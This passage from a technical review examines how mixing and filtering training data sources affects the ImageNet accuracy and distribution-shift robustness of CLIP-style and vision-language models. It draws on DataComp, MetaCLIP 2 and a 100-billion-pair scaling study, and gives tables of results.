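Models trained on the unfiltered pool scored 17.6% on ImageNet and 15.2% on the shifted sets at the medium scale, 45.9% and 37.8% at the large scale, and 72.3% and 61.2% at the xlarge scale. Joining these results on the probit scale gives a reference line for the accuracy to expect on the shifted sets at each ImageNet accuracy. At the medium and large scales, models trained on random subsets of at least a tenth of the pool fall within half a percentage point of this line. Because the line joins models with different encoders, a distance of about one percentage point from it means little.

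### Dilution among external sources

Gadre and colleagues also trained models on five of the sources from the dilution experiments, without using their own pool. The last column of the table uses the published accuracies to estimate how far each model's accuracy under distribution shift is from the pool's line.

| Training data, medium scale | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) | Distance from the pool's line (points) |
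|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 22.9 | 19.1 | −0.3 |
| LAION | 27.0 | 21.5 | −1.1 |
| CC-12M | 24.5 | 18.9 | −1.7 |
| RedCaps | 23.7 | 16.6 | −3.4 |
| YFCC | 23.2 | 13.7 | −5.9 |
| CC-12M, LAION and Shutterstock | 34.2 | 27.8 | −0.5 |
| CC-12M, LAION and RedCaps | 37.6 | 28.7 | −2.3 |
| CC-12M, RedCaps, Shutterstock and YFCC | 36.0 | 26.8 | −2.9 |
| All five | 37.1 | 28.5 | −2.1 |

Every combination was at least 7 points more accurate on ImageNet than the best single source, and was also more accurate on the shifted sets. Each combination's distance from the line was between those of its sources, as expected if mixing dilutes robustness. The evidence is clearest for the two combinations that include YFCC, which are about 2 to 3 points below Shutterstock on this measure. The combination of CC-12M, LAION and Shutterstock is too close to Shutterstock alone to distinguish them. These models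 used a different encoder from Nguyen and colleagues' ResNet-50, so the pattern does not seem to depend on that network.

The gain in accuracy probably comes from having more distinct images. At the medium scale, a model goes through CC-12M's 10 million pairs about 13 times, but through all five sources together only about twice, so pooling replaces repeated pairs with new ones. At the small scale, the combinations contain more pairs than a training run can process, so each added source displaces fresh pairs from the others, including good sources such as CC-12M. Pooling did not help at this scale, where CC-12M alone scored 9.9% on ImageNet and the combinations scored 9.1% to 9.7%.

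Even at the medium scale, adding sources did not always help. Adding about 30 million pairs from Shutterstock and YFCC to the other three sources lowered ImageNet accuracy from 37.6% to 37.1%. The model trained on those three sources alone was much more accurate than one trained on 38 million filtered pairs from the pool, which scored 27.3%. This comparison favours the external sources, because their builders selected them from larger collections, while the filter could choose from only 128 million pairs.

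### Photographs and vector graphics from one site

Gadre and colleagues also divided a larger Shutterstock collection, with 106 million images, by type. More than half were photographs.

| Shutterstock images (accuracy in %) | ImageNet, medium scale | Shifted sets, medium scale | ImageNet, large scale | Shifted sets, large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 34.2 | 20.9 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Vector graphics | 7.2 | 15.1 | 12.6 | 22.3 |
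| All types | 31.3 | 25.4 | 50.0 | 41.2 |

The model trained on vector graphics was more accurate on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, which puts it far above the pool's line. The model trained on photographs was far below the line, and the one trained on all the images was in between. At the large scale, training on all the images instead of only photographs also raised accuracy on the shifted sets by almost 11 points and on ImageNet slightly. As in the experiments that sorted LAION by style, a mixture can be less robust than its best component and still produce by far the best model.

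Gadre and colleagues used only the photographs in most of their later combinations because they had found that this subset performed best. The photographs gave the highest ImageNet accuracy at the medium scale, but not the highest accuracy on the shifted sets at either scale. Someone who compares sources only on ImageNet could discard the images that contribute most to robustness.

### Adding sources to filtered web data

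Gadre and colleagues tested whether adding smaller sources to a large web dataset helps, which is the more practical question for someone who already has one. At the large scale, they started with the 30% of the pool that had the highest CLIP scores, or 384 million pairs. They then added roughly 100 million pairs from CC-12M, YFCC, RedCaps and the Shutterstock photographs, and in some runs repeated these additions to give them more weight. They also tried adding COYO, a collection of 700 million pairs from Common Crawl.

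| Training data, large scale (accuracy in %) | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pool | 57.8 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Filtered pool and four sources | 60.9 | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| Same, with the four sources repeated twice | 62.1 | 50.9 | 54.1 |
| Same, with the four sources repeated six times | 63.5 | 51.5 | 53.2 |
| COYO | 54.7 | 45.6 | 48.6 |
| Filtered pool and COYO | 56.1 | 47.2 | 51.3 |
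| Pool with a stricter filter, no additions | 63.1 | 50.8 | 53.7 |

Adding the four sources, each repeated twice, raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points, the gain the paper highlights, and accuracy on the shifted sets by 3.5 points. The model was about 0.8 points below the pool's line, compared with 0.5 for the filtered pool alone, so the additions moved it almost entirely along that line. Repeating the sources six times, which made them about 60% of the training data, raised ImageNet accuracy further but lowered the average over all 38 tasks.

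Another run added 15 million pairs each from LAION and Shutterstock, along with CC-12M, YFCC and RedCaps, all repeated eight times. This model scored 62.4% on ImageNet, about the same as the model with the four sources repeated twice, and 52.0% on the shifted sets, a point higher. The Shutterstock photographs in the four-source additions may account for some of the difference.

Adding COYO to the filtered pool lowered all three scores. COYO would make up almost two-thirds of the combined data, and a model trained only on COYO was worse than one trained on the filtered pool. The accuracy of a model trained on both fell between the two.

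Whether added data helped also depended on the task. Adding 600 million LAION images with machine-written captions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.8% to 52.2% but raised the score on retrieval (mostly matching images with captions) from 46.6% to 49.8%.

The four sources helped less at the xlarge scale, where they made up less than 3% of the data before repetition. They helped most when repeated six times, which raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6% on ImageNet and from 65.5% to 67.1% on the shifted sets. Better filtering without these sources gave higher accuracy, at 79.2% and 67.9%.

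### What filtering does to the trend line

The best filter kept pairs whose CLIP scores were in the top 30% and whose images resembled ImageNet's. To find those images, Gadre and colleagues sorted all the images into 100,000 groups and kept each group that was the nearest one to at least one ImageNet training image. At the xlarge scale, the filter kept 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs. It raised accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% on ImageNet and from 61.2% to 67.9% on the shifted sets.

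Gadre and colleagues plotted the accuracies of models trained with different filters and found that they followed one reliable trend, above that of ImageNet-trained models. Filtering therefore mainly moved models along this trend, so the gains from filtering do not show that it made models more robust for their level of accuracy. The published accuracies suggest some smaller differences between filters.

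| Filter (accuracy in %) | Scale | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Expected from the unfiltered line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Medium | 27.3 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Similarity to ImageNet | Medium | 26.8 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| CLIP score | Large | 57.8 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| Similarity to ImageNet | Large | 57.2 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| Both | Large | 63.1 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| CLIP score | Xlarge | 76.4 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
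| Both | Xlarge | 79.2 | 67.9 | 68.2 |

Filtering by CLIP score left models on almost the same line as no filtering. Selecting images for their similarity to ImageNet lowered the line by 1 to 2 points at the medium and large scales. A stronger version, which drew more images from the groups that contain more ImageNet images, produced a model with 26.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 19.6% on the shifted sets, about 3 points below the line. A drop like this is expected when selection removes kinds of images that ImageNet lacks.

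In theory, filtering improves robustness only if the filter model is more robust than models trained on the unfiltered data. Nguyen and colleagues assumed this was true of OpenAI's CLIP, but the DataComp figures do not support the assumption. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the shifted sets, only about half a point above the line for models trained on unfiltered data. With so small a difference, the theorem predicts almost no change in robustness, which matches the CLIP-score results.

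This also helps explain why LAION does well. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether its robustness came from Common Crawl or from its CLIP-score filter. When Gadre and colleagues applied the LAION-2B filter to their pool, the models stayed within a point of the unfiltered line at the medium, large and xlarge scales. LAION's advantage on renditions therefore probably comes mostly from the variety of images on the web, although an average over six test sets can't confirm this for ImageNet-R alone. The pool and LAION-2B are also about equally good sources when filtered the same way. Training on 130 million pairs from each gave ImageNet accuracies of 55.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

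The best filter depends on the amount of data available. At the small scale, requiring pairs to pass both tests left only 1.4 million pairs and gave 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for the CLIP-score filter alone. At the large scale, requiring both gave accuracy 5 points higher than the CLIP-score filter alone. Small experiments still predicted the ranking of filters in larger ones fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between ImageNet accuracies at different scales.

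### Combining languages

Adding captions in other languages also mixes sources, because those captions come from different websites and often describe different things. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on public web data in which about 44% of the captions were English. The data totaled 5 billion pairs, according to slides for the paper.

The researchers balanced the concepts in each language separately. They listed words and names from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, then counted how many captions mentioned each one. If a concept had more than $t$ matches, they kept each match with a probability of $t$ divided by the number of matches. With a threshold of 170,000, they would keep about one in ten matches for a concept that had 1.7 million, though captions that also matched a rarer concept would be more likely to be kept.

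The same threshold does not suit every language, because in a language with few pages, even common concepts may have fewer than 170,000 matches, so the threshold does not limit them. The researchers therefore chose each language's threshold so that rare concepts supplied the same share of matches as in English, about 6%. With a small ViT-B/32 encoder, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%, although an English-only model reached 67.5%.

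The main experiment varied the data, model size and amount of training. The last column gives accuracy on a collection of landmarks from around the world.

| Encoder and training data | Pairs processed (billions) | ImageNet (%) | Landmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, English | 13 | 79.5 | – |
| ViT-L/14, all languages | 29 | 78.8 | – |
| ViT-H/14, English | 13 | 80.4 | 52.8 |
| ViT-H/14, other languages | 17 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
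| ViT-H/14, all languages | 13 | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| ViT-H/14, all languages | 29 | 81.3 | 69.0 |

The larger ViT-H/14 model lost 0.9 points on ImageNet when other languages replaced more than half of the English pairs and total training stayed at 13 billion pairs. It gained 0.9 points when the researchers instead kept the same amount of English training and added the other languages, for a total of 29 billion pairs. The smaller ViT-L/14 model lost accuracy even with the extra training. Chuang and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from both English and non-English data. They did not train an English-only model on 29 billion pairs, so some of the larger model's gain may come from longer training.

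With no extra training, the multilingual mixture scored 13 points higher than English data on landmarks, which closed most of the gap between the English and non-English models. It did slightly worse on ImageNet. Chuang and colleagues report accuracy rather than trend lines and don't give results on the sketch or rendition tests, so their results don't show whether multilingual data affects robustness measured in either of these ways.

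### Training on 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether increasing the amount of data alone would help. They collected 100 billion pairs from the web with almost no filtering and took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained SigLIP models, a variant of CLIP, for the same number of steps on each dataset. Training on the full set used each pair once, while training on the 10-billion sample used each pair ten times.

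| Accuracy of the largest model (%) | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Household objects from homes around the world | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Guessing where a household photograph was taken | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

Training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion hardly improved accuracy on standard benchmarks but did improve it on tests of cultural diversity. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rare cultural concepts, which become noticeable only in a very large sample. Most of this improvement was in guessing locations. Recognition of household objects improved by only 1.2 points, not much more than ImageNet accuracy did. The study does not report trend lines, but these small, similar gains would be expected if a larger random sample moves a model along the same trend line.

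Changing the composition had clearer effects. Wang and colleagues used an OpenAI CLIP model to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. Filtering improved results on Western-centric benchmarks but worsened them on cultural diversity benchmarks. A filter they had trained on multilingual data had the same effect. The decline on cultural diversity would probably not show up in DataComp's ImageNet-derived test sets.

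They also raised the share of seven rare languages, which together made up less than 1% of the data, to 1% each. Image-text retrieval improved significantly in those languages and got slightly worse in common ones. Giving a neglected source a small, fixed share of the data can therefore improve results for that source even when collecting more data from the whole web does little.

### Filtering and mixing for models that generate text

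*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, initially suggested that filtering was important. It compared four existing text collections using models with 7 billion parameters. RefinedWeb, which comes only from Common Crawl, gave better results than RedPajama and Dolma, even though those also include curated sources such as Wikipedia. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding Wikipedia, because the collections also used different methods to extract and filter text from web pages. Li and colleagues found that the extraction method alone could change scores by at least 2.5 points.

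In *DataComp-VLM*, a later benchmark for vision-language models, Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) found instead that the choice of mixture mattered more than filtering. They collected 160 datasets of four types: image-caption pairs, documents that combine text and images, plain text, and instructions with responses. They then trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on mixtures with many instruction examples improved faster than those trained on mixtures with many captions, and their advantage grew with scale. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset averaged 63.6% accuracy on 33 tasks, 5.4 points more than with the best previous open dataset.

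The two DataComp results for images are compatible because they involved different choices about data. The original benchmark started with one broad crawl with many poor captions, so removing bad pairs helped a great deal. Farina and colleagues combined types of data that teach different skills, and filtering image captions cannot replace the practice in following instructions that a model gets from instruction data. Neither gain implies greater robustness to sketches or unfamiliar viewpoints, and Farina and colleagues report average accuracy rather than trend lines.

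Xie and colleagues also argue that developers of vision-language models rely too much on quality filtering and neglect the data's difficulty and diversity. They score whole datasets instead of individual examples, which makes it practical to compare hundreds of sources. The growing benefit of instruction data in Farina and colleagues' experiments suggests that the best proportions may change with scale. A small trial might therefore find a better mixture but not the best one for a larger model.

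*Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) describes a method for CLIP-style training that chooses batches to match a desired distribution of concepts, which gives finer control than fixing the share of each website. A developer can set the distribution for a particular task, for example to include more images of furniture or animals, but the experiments with photographs and drawings suggest that the style of those images would also need controlling.
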